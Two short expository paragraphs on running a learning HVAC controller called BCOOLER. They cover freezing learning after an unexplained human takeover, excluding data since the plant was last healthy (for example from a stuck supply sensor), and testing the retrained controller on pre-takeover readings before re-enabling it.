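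After an unexplained takeover, the engineers should freeze learning. If the cause was a supply sensor stuck at 43°F for six hours, 72 of that day's 288 examples would teach the controller that the water stays at 43°F whatever the controller does. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) mentions turning off learning when someone presses the stop button. In a plant, the engineers must also exclude from training all data recorded since the plant was last known to be healthy, because the fault may have started hours before the takeover.

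The control system can keep logging during the freeze, so little is lost. A three-day freeze holds back fewer than 900 of the roughly 10,000 examples that BCOOLER had for a month. When the engineers find the cause, they remove or correct the affected data and retrain. Before re-enabling the controller, they should test the new version on the readings from just before the takeover. If it takes the same actions and the fault was in the controller, the retraining hasn't fixed it.
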